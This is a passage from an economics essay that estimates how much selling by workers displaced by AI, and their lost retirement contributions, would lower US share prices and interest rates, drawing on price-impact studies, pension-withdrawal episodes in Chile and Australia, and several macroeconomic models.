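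### How long the effect lasts

In the American data, the effect on prices was about as large after a year as in the first quarter. The margin of error grows too quickly to say much about later years.

In the model, selling lowers prices for as long as the sellers stay out of the market. If other investors expect the sellers to return, they are more willing to buy in the meantime, so prices fall less. The table uses the same values as before.

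| Part of the selling that reverses each year | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| 4% (Gabaix and Koijen's assumption) | 5.0 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 |

A worker who finds a similar job within a year and starts saving again belongs near the bottom of the table, while the claims manager belongs near the top if she never works again. Even then, her selling is not entirely permanent, because she would have sold many of the same shares in retirement.

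Prices would also start to fall before she sold. With these values, selling that investors expect in three years already has about 64% of its full effect.

### Objections and replies

*Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Vayanos, 2020), a conference discussion of an early draft, called the estimates "surprisingly large" but not out of line with evidence from bond markets. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve bought $600 billion of bonds, or 4.4% of the government bond market, which lowered the ten-year yield by at least 0.15 percentage points. That raises the price of a ten-year bond by 1.5%, a multiplier of about $0.33 per dollar bought. Shares resemble much longer bonds, because most of their payouts are far in the future, and adjusting for this raises the multiplier to about $1. Shares are also riskier, and in Vayanos's calculation doubling the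 risk would quadruple the multiplier. On this evidence a multiplier of several dollars is plausible, though it is many times what most economists in the survey expected.

*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2022) supports Gabaix and Koijen with evidence from individual trades. Bouchaud chairs Capital Fund Management, a Paris hedge fund that deliberately made random trades in 2010 and 2011. In the short term, these trades moved prices as much as the fund's usual trades and other investors' trades did. Since a random trade contains no information about a company, this is good evidence that uninformed selling moves prices, at least for a while.

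The most serious criticism concerns what economists infer from investors' reluctance to trade. Van Binsbergen and his co-authors imagine that the Federal Reserve promises to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year. The price jumps at once, but investors have no reason to sell until the year is nearly over, because until then they can expect the same return as before. They would sell heavily as soon as the Fed began to withdraw its support, but an economist who saw only the price rise and the lack of selling would wrongly conclude that they ignore prices. If investors can trade every day and a price change lasts two years on average, van Binsbergen and his co-authors calculate that the usual methods yield only 1/730 of investors' true sensitivity to prices.

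Chaudhry (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, a reply with the same title, compares this to a sale on breakfast cereal. Customers stock up if a shop cuts the price by 10% for one day, but they buy only a little more if the cut is permanent. The response to the permanent cut is the relevant one when a change in demand lasts, as it would if displaced workers stayed out of work for years. Van Binsbergen and colleagues themselves find that a permanent change in demand can plausibly have a multiplier of about 2 or more, even if no investor has to follow rigid rules. Their criticism therefore weakens the claim that investors ignore bargains more than it weakens the claim that selling lowers prices.

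Other critics doubt that economists can measure investors' sensitivity to prices without assuming a good deal about how investors think. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026), in *A Trilemma for Asset Demand Estimation*, argue that data on prices and holdings are not enough to measure it. Their earlier paper, *Demand-System Asset Pricing* (2025), found that the errors are largest for close substitutes, such as the shares of two similar companies, and smaller for broad groups of assets, which is somewhat reassuring for estimates of the whole market. But Haddad, He and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, warn that whole-market estimates need several independent sources of change over time, which are hard to find. Bastianello (2026), in *Expectations and Inelastic Markets*, points out that a price multiplier also reflects changes in what investors expect, so it does not necessarily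 measure their sensitivity to price. The multiplier is still more useful than that sensitivity for forecasting what layoffs would do to the market, as long as expectations change in a similar way to when the multiplier was estimated.

When people move money from shares to bonds, interest rates drop, which could offset some of the fall in share prices. *Dissecting the Aggregate Market Elasticity* (Duarte, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an economy where everyone can trade freely, the price of an asset that pays out all of national output does not move, because the offset is complete. With passive investors and limits on borrowing, the multiplier for that asset is about 0.7. For shares it is above 8, because dividends rise and fall much more than output does. The multiplier also increases in bad times, so one measured over 25 mostly calm years could be too low for a period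 of mass layoffs.

For lasting sales across the whole market, a multiplier of 2 to 5 is reasonable. The low end is close to what van Binsbergen and colleagues find without any rigid rules, and the high end is Gabaix and Koijen's main estimate. In a crisis, a multiplier of 8 is possible.

### Multiples of 75 to 100

Block's multiple of 75 to 100 for the largest companies is close to Michael Green's estimate. In Buyside Digest's *Markets Aren’t Driven by Fundamentals* (January 2026), Green said a dollar flowing into Nvidia, Apple or Microsoft adds $50 to $100 to the company's value, while a dollar flowing into the index adds about $8 to the index's value. In June he told Excess Returns that his method builds on Bouchaud's work on how trades move prices.

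Bouchaud's work does contain multipliers that high, but they apply to small trades and do not last. Studies of many markets have found that the price change during a trade is roughly:

Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the number of shares someone buys, V is the total number traded over the same period, σ is the stock's volatility over that period, and Y is about 0.5 for American stocks. Suppose a stock's volatility is 2.5% a day and 0.5% of the company changes hands daily. An investor who buys 1% of the day's volume buys 0.005% of the company and raises the price by 0.125%, so the multiplier is 0.125 / 0.005 = 25.

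Because of the square root, smaller trades have higher multipliers. In the same example, a trade one tenth as large has a multiplier of 79, and a trade ten times as large has a multiplier of 8. Bouchaud calls the multiplier meaningless over such short periods, since most of the price change soon fades. The lasting multiplier is about 1. If Green's $50 to $100 comes from this formula, it describes the immediate effect of a very small trade and is little help in estimating the effect of months of selling by millions of people.

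Other studies of single companies also find low multipliers, with most of those listed by Gabaix and Koijen between 0.7 and 2.5. Ford and General Motors shares are close substitutes, so investors need only a small discount to switch from one to the other. The stock market as a whole has no equally close substitute, so its multiplier is higher. Estimates for groups of similar companies, such as large ones or ones with cheap shares, are around 5.

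Green has better evidence that the largest companies' prices respond more to trading than other companies' prices do. He argues that Apple, worth $3.6 trillion, is 36 times the size of a $100 billion company but perhaps only five times as easy to trade, according to *Passive Investing's Risks Mount, Simplify's Green Says*. On those figures, Apple's multiplier would be about seven times the smaller company's, or 7 to 14 if the smaller company's were 1 to 2. Klement, in *The butterfly effect index funds*, cites research by Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche that also found demand to be less sensitive to price for larger companies. But Klement reports that index investing has raised the relative size of the largest companies by only about 0.3% a quarter, while Green told Excess Returns that index funds and similar investors lift the largest shares by about 18% a year.

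Green's own figures also conflict with each other when index funds sell. Suppose the largest companies make up a third of the index. For every dollar that savers withdraw, the fund sells 33 cents of those companies. At a multiplier of 75, those companies lose $25 of value, about three times the $8 that Green gives for the entire index. For the index to lose only $8, the other companies would have to gain $17 while the fund was selling them too. If the other companies' value didn't change, the multiplier for the largest companies could be at most 24.

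Green also said net flows of $600 billion to $700 billion had been capable of adding $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the value of the world's stock markets in 2025. If each dollar of net flows added $8 of market value, those flows would explain about $5 trillion. Higher profits, or expectations of higher profits, could explain the rest.

### When governments moved the market

Vayanos suggested testing the estimate on specific episodes. In August 1998 Hong Kong's government bought 6% of its stock market, and shares rose 24%, according to Chicago Booth. That suggests a multiplier of 4. But the government was defending the market against speculators in a financial crisis, and some of the rise may have come from investors' relief that it had acted.

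Chile's pension withdrawals are closer to what Block describes, because millions of people took out retirement savings within a short time. Chile's private pension funds held $202 billion in June 2020, according to Fitch's *Chilean Central Bank Measures Reduce Banks’ Risks from Pension Withdrawal*. In July Congress let savers withdraw up to 10% of their accounts, and approved two more rounds over the following year. Savers withdrew $49 billion over the three rounds, according to BloombergQuint's *Chile’s Central Bank Warns Forced Asset Sales Are Biggest Risk* (2021). The funds shrank from about 80% of Chile's yearly output to less than 60%. Okuda's *Post-Pandemic Changes to Chile’s Financial Markets* (2025) compares the loss to about nine years of contributions.

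The central bank immediately lent to the pension funds, bought bank bonds from them and bought back its own bonds, so the funds could raise cash without selling everything on the open market. The pension regulator relaxed the limits on what funds could hold, which spared them from selling hard-to-trade investments. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, credits these measures for the lack of clear price effects when the first withdrawal was announced.

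*Retirement Funds Early Access During a Pandemic*, a seminar summary from the Australian research center CEPAR, reports a different result for the same withdrawal. Share prices reacted to the news by amounts that varied widely between companies, and pension funds' selling hurt returns. The peso rose against the dollar, as one would expect if the funds were selling foreign investments to pay savers in pesos.

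The damage was clearer by late 2021, when the yield on Chile's 2030 government bond reached 6.81%, up from a low of 2.5% within the previous year. The Central Bank of Chile noted in its *FSR Summary, second half 2021* (2021) that government bond yields had been among the most volatile in emerging markets. The bank also feared rising inflation and was tightening monetary policy, so the withdrawals can't account for the whole change in yields. Chilean shares had done worse than foreign ones, which the bank blamed partly on the withdrawals and partly on government deficits and political uncertainty. Okuda found that the stock market had still not fully recovered several years later, with fewer shares traded and lower valuation multiples than before the pandemic.

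Chileans withdrew about a quarter of their pension funds' assets. The same proportion of American retirement savings would be about $12 trillion. The withdrawals did not cause a sudden collapse in Chilean share prices, although the central bank's help probably mattered a great deal. We can't calculate a reliable multiplier from this episode, because the central bank absorbed some of the selling and the funds also sold bonds and foreign assets.

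Australia also let people withdraw retirement savings early, as *Early pension withdrawals in Chile during the pandemic* notes. People in financial difficulty could withdraw up to A$10,000 in each of two rounds in 2020. They took out roughly A$36 billion, a little over 1% of the country's retirement savings. Australian shares were worth about A$2 trillion at the time. If a quarter of the money came from selling those shares, a multiplier of 5 implies that prices fell by about 2%. Nobody could detect a 2% effect in a year when the market fell by more than a third and then recovered most of the loss.

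### An estimate for 10 million workers

Suppose AI displaces 10 million well-paid workers, slightly more than in the earlier illustration of Block's forecast. If each household's yearly swing from buying shares to selling them is $30,000, slightly more than the $28,000 calculated for the claims manager, the total is $300 billion a year. Green puts the net flow into American retirement accounts at about $200 billion a year, so Block could well be right that this flow would turn negative.

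The American stock market was worth roughly $50 trillion in late 2021, according to Chicago Booth. The S&P 500 has since risen by about half, which suggests a value of around $75 trillion today. The $300 billion is 0.4% of that. Share prices would fall by 2% at a multiplier of 5 and by 0.4% at a multiplier of 1.

Gabaix and Koijen's model adds up flows over time, so prices would keep falling if the selling continued. It also counts missing contributions as selling because it measures flows against the steady inflow that investors are used to. The table varies the amounts and the length of time. The $66,000 is the claims manager's swing in the original example.

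| Yearly swing per worker | Duration | Total, as a share of the market | Fall at a multiplier of 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1 year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| $30,000 | 1 year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2% | 3.2% |
| $66,000 | 1 year | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 7% |
| $30,000 | 5 years | 2% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| $66,000 | 5 years | 4.4% | 4.4% | 9% | 22% | 35% |

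The first row may be the most realistic for a single year, since many displaced workers would have earned and saved less than the claims manager. The last row requires all 10 million to stay out of work for five years and sell more than twice as much as the Norwegian and American records support. Some of the money displaced workers spend would also go to people who use it to buy shares, which would reduce the net outflow.

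Workers who keep their jobs could add as much selling as those who lose them. If 50 million other office workers had an average of $100,000 in shares, and fear of AI led them to move a tenth of that into bonds, they would sell $500 billion. At a multiplier of 5, this would lower prices by another 3.3%.

Selling alone is very unlikely to cause a crash on the scale Block expects. At a multiplier of 5, halving share prices would take sales of about $7.5 trillion, or $750,000 for each of the 10 million displaced workers, which is more than the claims manager's entire savings of $500,000. For $300 billion of selling to lower prices by 30% within a year, the multiplier for the whole market would have to be 75, and even Green's figure for the index is only 8.

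Higher profits could make up for the smaller falls. If the valuation multiple drops by 2%, after-tax profits, now about $4 trillion a year, have to rise by about 2%, or $80 billion, to keep share prices where they were. Replacing 10 million workers at the insurer's saving of $96,000 each would add about $760 billion a year after tax, if companies kept all the savings.

| Fall caused by selling | Rise in profits needed to offset it | Part of the savings companies must keep |
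|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 4% | 4% | 22% |
| 10% | 11% | 59% |
| 16% | 19% | All |

Companies would have to keep more than this if lower spending by displaced workers reduced company sales. Some of the savings would go to employers without shareholders, such as government agencies and nonprofit hospitals, and would not raise share prices.

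## Who would buy the shares, and what would happen to interest rates

In the earlier illustration, 10 million layoffs shift the balance toward selling shares by $300 billion a year. About a third of that comes from workers selling shares, and the rest from contributions they stop making. Companies, rich households and foreigners are the most likely to make up the difference, but AI companies want money from the same investors.

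### Companies that buy back their own shares

Companies in the S&P 500 spent a record $825.4 billion buying back their own shares in the first three quarters of 2026, 15% more than in the same period of 2025. 金融界's *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm Birinyi Associates. At that pace, the companies would spend about $1.1 trillion in a year, more than five times the $200 billion that Michael Green gives as the net flow into retirement accounts.

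These purchases already support today's prices, so only additional buybacks would offset the workers' selling. Companies that replace workers would have money to buy back more shares. The insurer could offset the claims manager's entire $28,000 swing by spending 37% of its $76,000 after-tax gain on buybacks.

But companies tend to buy back fewer shares when they are worried. Buybacks fell by 20.1% in the second quarter of 2025, a time of economic uncertainty, and rose by only 6.2% in the third, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion* (2025). At the current pace of buybacks, a similar drop lasting a year would remove about $220 billion of buying, almost three quarters as much as the layoffs.

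Many companies also stop buying back shares for some weeks before they report results. In October 2026, daily buybacks were about 40% below their average for the year, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 张's *企业回购重启，华尔街最大买家即将按下买入键？* (2026). If bad news about layoffs arrived in such a month, the market's biggest regular buyers would be buying much less than usual.

Block expects shares in the largest technology companies to fall furthest. Alphabet and Meta have already cut their buybacks to spend the money on AI, while banks and energy companies are buying back more of their own shares, 金融界 reports. Technology companies as a group were still the largest source of the $572 billion that companies worldwide spent on buybacks in the second quarter, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

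### Rich households and foreigners

The richest 1% of American households own about $33 trillion of shares outside pensions. They could buy the $300 billion of shares by adding less than 1% to what they own. They would need cash to do so, and some of it would come from the income that AI would shift from workers to shareholders.

Suppose the insurer pays its $76,000 gain to shareholders, who put $28,000 of it into shares and spend the rest. The claims manager sells $10,000 of shares to live on. Together, she and the shareholders put a net $18,000 into shares, the same amount she and her employer used to put into her 401(k), but richer people now own the shares.

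Shareholders may not want to buy more shares at today's prices. Many already have most of their wealth in shares, and government bonds pay about 5%. Gabaix and Koijen's estimates suggest that investors change their holdings very little unless prices move a lot, so even shareholders with enough money to buy might not do so without a discount.

If foreigners owned just a tenth of American shares, roughly what they owned in 2004, their holdings would be worth about $7.5 trillion, and they could buy the $300 billion of shares by increasing those holdings by 4%. Foreign office workers who fear AI also have a reason to buy American shares, since many of the companies whose AI might replace them are American. But if AI did replace them, they would sell shares too.

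### New shares and bonds from AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026. It was the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If eight million households each sold $10,000 of shares in a year, the total would be about the same.

According to 张, Goldman Sachs expects American companies to issue new shares in 2027 worth less than 1% of the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies. If that index is worth about $75 trillion, new shares would total less than $750 billion. Buybacks at the 2026 pace would exceed that limit by $350 billion, so companies as a group would still be taking shares off the market. That margin is only slightly larger than the $300 billion swing from the layoffs.

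AI companies also borrow. In November, the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). A pension fund that buys these bonds has less money for shares.

When Anthropic sells new shares or bonds, it can spend the money on computing power that may earn profits for the new shareholders, whereas a displaced worker like the claims manager spends the money from her shares on the mortgage. If Anthropic's investment pays off, the new shares need not make existing ones less valuable. But investors have to provide the money years before they know whether the investment will succeed.

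### If only workers save

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes an economy in which owners save nothing, so all investment comes from wages. People work when young and save part of their pay to buy machines and learn skills. When old, they spend all the income they earn from both.

Smarter machines do the work of the young, who are unskilled, but make older, skilled workers more productive. In the paper's example, young people save half their wage, and machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The old, who own the machines, enjoy a boom, but the wage of the young falls from 5.10 to 2.53, so their saving also falls by about half.

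The next generation therefore starts work with fewer machines and less money for training, which pushes its wages down further. Total output still ends up higher than before the machines improved, but everyone born after the lucky generation is worse off than people were before the improvement.

In the two-generation model of share prices, halving wages would halve the price of a fixed number of shares. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, people buy fewer machines instead, so the economy ends up with less capital. This takes decades, because each period in the model lasts half a lifetime. Owners do very well in the first years, so the model gives little support to Block's prediction of a crash within a few years. Junior workers do suffer first in the model, as Block expects.

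Later papers with the same basic mechanism are less bleak. In Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda's *Robots* (2015), better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little. In some versions of the model, small improvements do lasting harm, while large ones eventually make people better off. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) also found that automation could leave everyone worse off in the long run, but only under certain conditions.

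The assumption that the old spend everything fits the United States badly, since rich retirees keep most of their wealth.

### When owners can pay for AI without workers

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, let owners save and ask when their saving is enough. They call the turning point "breakaway". It comes when this surplus reaches zero:

B = (saving from capital income) + (saving from AI's earnings) − (investment needed)

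The required investment is the cost of maintaining machines and AI systems and continuing to automate at a given pace. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 50 and the owners of capital and AI earn 50. If owners save 40% of their income, they save 20. If the required investment is 23, the other 3 must come from workers' savings. If AI then moves another 10 from wages to owners, owners save 24 and can fund all of the investment themselves.

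Owners can reach this point even if automation makes the economy less productive. If output fell to 98 but wages fell to 39, owners would earn 59 and save 23.6, which is still enough. They can also reach it while people still do much of the work.

Breakaway may not last, because the cost of automation can rise. In the paper's main example, the cost of automating at a steady pace doubles each time the share of tasks left to humans halves. Breakaway can last only if owners' saving rises at least as fast as the total investment needed.

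Edhan and Hellman's paper is theoretical, but a rough comparison suggests that American owners could already pay for the AI boom. AI investment was about 2% of output in February 2026, and after-tax profits were 12.2% of output in the third quarter, so owners would need to invest only about a sixth of those profits. They also have to pay for other kinds of growth, and the profits often belong to different companies from the ones building data centers, which is why AI companies sell shares and bonds. Still, lost retirement contributions alone seem unlikely to stop the investment.

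### Household wealth when workers cannot insure their pay

People also save in case they lose their jobs, and *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) includes this motive. Households in its model move between skilled and unskilled work and cannot buy insurance against the change. Automation lowers pay for unskilled workers and raises it for skilled workers.

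In the pessimistic scenario, automation lowers household wealth by 20% in the long run. Wealth rises by 63% in an optimistic scenario, in which AI makes the economy more productive, replaces fewer unskilled workers and makes less of the existing equipment obsolete. Changing only the assumption about how automation affects workers' chances of moving into skilled work can reverse the pessimistic result. The table shows the effect of this change, with the amount of automation and everything else in the pessimistic scenario kept the same.

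| Effect of automation on moving into skilled work | Household wealth, compared with no automation | Yearly return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it harder | −20% | 0.1% |
| None | +6% | 1.0% |
| Makes it easier | +14% | 3.5% |

Without automation, the return is 13.8%. It falls so far with automation mainly because Bayraktar assumes that AI quickly makes old equipment obsolete, so that about 19% of capital wears out or becomes useless each year, up from 6%. These low returns hurt owners because their capital earns less, whereas a lower discount rate would raise the price of what they own.

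The model has no share price, since a unit of capital always costs the same. It also assumes that skilled workers gain, although Block expects AI to displace accountants and lawyers. Its results are therefore less useful for predicting the stock market than for showing how much the outcome depends on whether displaced workers find good jobs. Bayraktar roughly compares the model with American data and finds that the current economy is near the boundary between the two scenarios.

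Even in the optimistic scenario, poor unskilled households consume 17% less than they would without automation.

### Why AI could push interest rates up or down

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) describes an argument by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish that interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer. People who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Fear that AI will kill everyone has the same effect, because people see no point in saving for a future they won't live to see. Chow and colleagues found that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth.

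A standard formula for the real interest rate on safe bonds, i, leaves out uncertainty:

i = ρ + γc

Here ρ is people's impatience, c is the yearly growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures risk aversion, as before. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points.

Faster growth can therefore lower share prices. In the formula P = D/(r − g), if r rises by two points along with the interest rate and payouts grow one point faster because the economy does, the gap between r and g widens from 4% to 5% and the price falls by 20%. If payouts grow two points faster because profits outpace the economy, the price doesn't change. If payouts grow three points faster, the price rises by a third. Shareholders gain only if profits grow much faster than people's consumption.

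Heavy investment also raises interest rates, because companies compete for savings to build data centers. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, compares this with the effect of longer lives, which lower the return on capital because people save more for retirement. Displaced workers do the opposite when they stop saving and spend what they have saved. AI could therefore increase the demand for savings while reducing the supply. And if people think owning capital will decide who controls AI, they will want a higher return to hold bonds instead.

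Saving by owners and worried workers pushes interest rates down. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that fear of the future could lead people to save more and buy safe assets, lowering rates for some years even if AI speeds up growth.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an AI boom in which interest rates rise and then fall. High share prices encourage companies to build AI systems, and the cost of building them pushes rates up. Once the systems exist, more income goes to capital owners, who save much of it, and rates settle below their level before the boom. If share prices fall early, the economy returns to where it began. If they fall after companies have built enough, the systems remain and workers' wages end up higher than they would have been. By this reasoning, forced selling would do more lasting damage early in the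 boom than late.

### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors expected AI to speed up growth, yields should instead rise when a surprisingly good model comes out.

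To check that this wasn't chance, the paper compared these dates with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen ones. It also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when forecasters moved the date earlier. Around the other 13, when they moved it later, yields changed too little to distinguish from chance. The result holds if any one date is left out, but leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically uncertain.

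Share prices showed no clear pattern. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, moved unusually around most of the releases. Lower bond yields should by themselves have raised share prices. Investors may also have become more worried about profits or risk, offsetting this, or the effect may have been too small to distinguish from the market's usual swings.

Andrews and Farboodi give several possible explanations for the fall in yields:

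- Investors expect slower growth in consumption. In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year.
- Investors think an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, is less likely. In the same model, its yearly probability would have to fall by about 0.1 percentage points.
- AI moves wealth to people who own shares, and the people who buy bonds expect to be poorer. Maresca has proposed this explanation.
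- The rich receive more income and save much of it, as Caballero argues.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which makes government bonds safer.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron use the falling yields to question whether investors expect slower growth. Kung has helped develop the explanation based on safer government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi's study found that the price of insurance against a US government default mostly didn't move unusually around the releases, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

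Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which their makers control, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expected closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains more widely. But there were few releases, and other explanations are possible.

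The 10-year yield was nevertheless above 5% in late 2026. News reports blamed this mainly on war, energy prices and strong jobs data, though borrowing by AI companies may also have contributed. Influences this large could easily mask a fall of 0.1 points around a model release. Andrews and Farboodi's data also end before yields reached 5%.

### McCluskey's scenario

In *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (Bayesian Investor, 2025), the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey imagines all these forces acting at once. In his scenario, half of American workers lose their jobs at the same time around 2030 and never work again. He admits that this is unrealistically fast and that many of his numbers are crude guesses.

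| Part of the scenario | McCluskey's guess |
|---|---|
| Wages that become company profits | $5 trillion a year |
| Rise in the value of shares held by US investors | $10 trillion, but possibly nearer $100 trillion |
| Retirement savings that the newly unemployed withdraw | More than 20% a year at first |
| Growth of the economy | 30% a year |
| Interest rates | About 30% |
| Extra government spending on the unemployed | $3 trillion a year |

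The $10 trillion gain is surprisingly small. At McCluskey's 18% tax rate, the extra $5 trillion would roughly double after-tax corporate profits. If the stock market is worth $75 trillion now, a $10 trillion gain means investors would pay about 10 times yearly profits instead of 19.

Selling could explain only part of that drop. McCluskey expects the withdrawals to bring in a little under $0.5 trillion a year in tax for a couple of years. If the government collected a quarter of each withdrawal, people would take out about $2 trillion a year. If 70% of that was in shares, they would sell about 1.9% of the market, and prices would fall by 9% a year at a price multiplier of 5. Two such years would lower prices by nearly a fifth, which doubled profits would more than offset.

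In his scenario, high interest rates cause the crisis. Businesses want to take advantage of 30% growth, and they try to borrow so much that rates rise to about 30%. A bond with six years left that pays $4 a year for each $100 borrowed would then be worth about $31. Banks own many bonds and mortgages like this. Customers would move their deposits to money market funds that pay far more, and the banks couldn't repay them all.

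McCluskey expects the government to rescue the banks, perhaps by having the Federal Reserve pay $18 trillion for assets worth $6 trillion. The government would also lose about $1.7 trillion a year in taxes on wages and get back only $1 trillion in taxes on profits, dividends and share gains. In his simulation with interest rates at 31%, the government ran deficits for 16 years. He thinks it more likely than not that investors would stop lending to the government before the deficits ended.

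His overall forecast is milder than you would expect from these numbers. He expects turmoil similar to the pandemic's, though less sudden than the crash of March 2020, and thinks markets would mostly recover within one or two years. That depends on governments reacting quickly and sensibly, and he doubts they will.

In the illustration of Block's forecast, 9 million people lose their jobs, about a ninth as many as in McCluskey's scenario. If the cost to the government shrank in proportion, its deficit would grow by about $0.4 trillion a year, or 1.2% of output, which it could probably borrow. Interest rates of 30% are also hard to imagine without growth close to 30%. The kind of financial trouble McCluskey describes is therefore a much greater danger if AI transforms the whole economy than if it replaces several million office workers.

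### What governments could do

Governments could pay displaced workers enough that they don't have to sell. If 10 million households would each sell $10,000 of shares a year, replacing that money would cost $100 billion a year, or 0.3% of output. These payments would not replace the workers' lost retirement contributions, which make up most of the $300 billion.

Shareholders might not gain from this. At a multiplier of 5, preventing $100 billion of sales a year keeps prices about 0.7% higher after one year and 3.3% higher after five. A permanent tax on profits that raised $100 billion a year would immediately lower after-tax profits, and so share prices, by about 2.5%. Borrowing the money would delay the tax, but the government would have to sell more bonds to investors who might otherwise buy shares.

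Larger programs would need much larger taxes. McCluskey suggests raising the effective tax rate on company profits from 18% to 35% and adding new taxes on consumption, land, electricity and computing hardware. Shareholders would keep 65 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 82, a cut of 21%. That cut could lower share prices more than the workers' selling would.

A tax on automation could also be expensive. In Bayraktar's optimistic scenario, a tax high enough to stop automation would protect unskilled workers' pay but give up the entire 63% gain in wealth. Sachs and Kotlikoff prefer to tax the older generation's windfall and share the revenue with the young. In their model, this can leave every generation better off, because the smarter machines produce more.

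If Congress waived the early withdrawal penalty on retirement accounts, it could offset some of the extra selling by also suspending retirees' required minimum withdrawals, as it did in 2009 and 2020.

If prices fell sharply anyway, the Federal Reserve could buy bonds. Its earlier $600 billion purchase lowered the 10-year yield by at least 0.15 percentage points. If the return investors require from shares (r) also fell by 0.15 points permanently, the gap between it and dividend growth (g) would narrow from 4% to 3.85%, and share prices would rise by about 4%. That would more than offset a year of selling by 10 million displaced workers, but a temporary fall in rates would help much less.

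The Fed pays for such purchases by creating money, which it can do safely only while inflation is low. In late 2026 prices were rising by 3.7% a year, and traders expected the Fed to raise interest rates. The problem is worse in McCluskey's scenario because people who can earn 30% elsewhere don't want to hold cash, so they spend it quickly, which pushes prices up. He guesses that creating $10 trillion to rescue the banks could raise prices by 5% to 75%.
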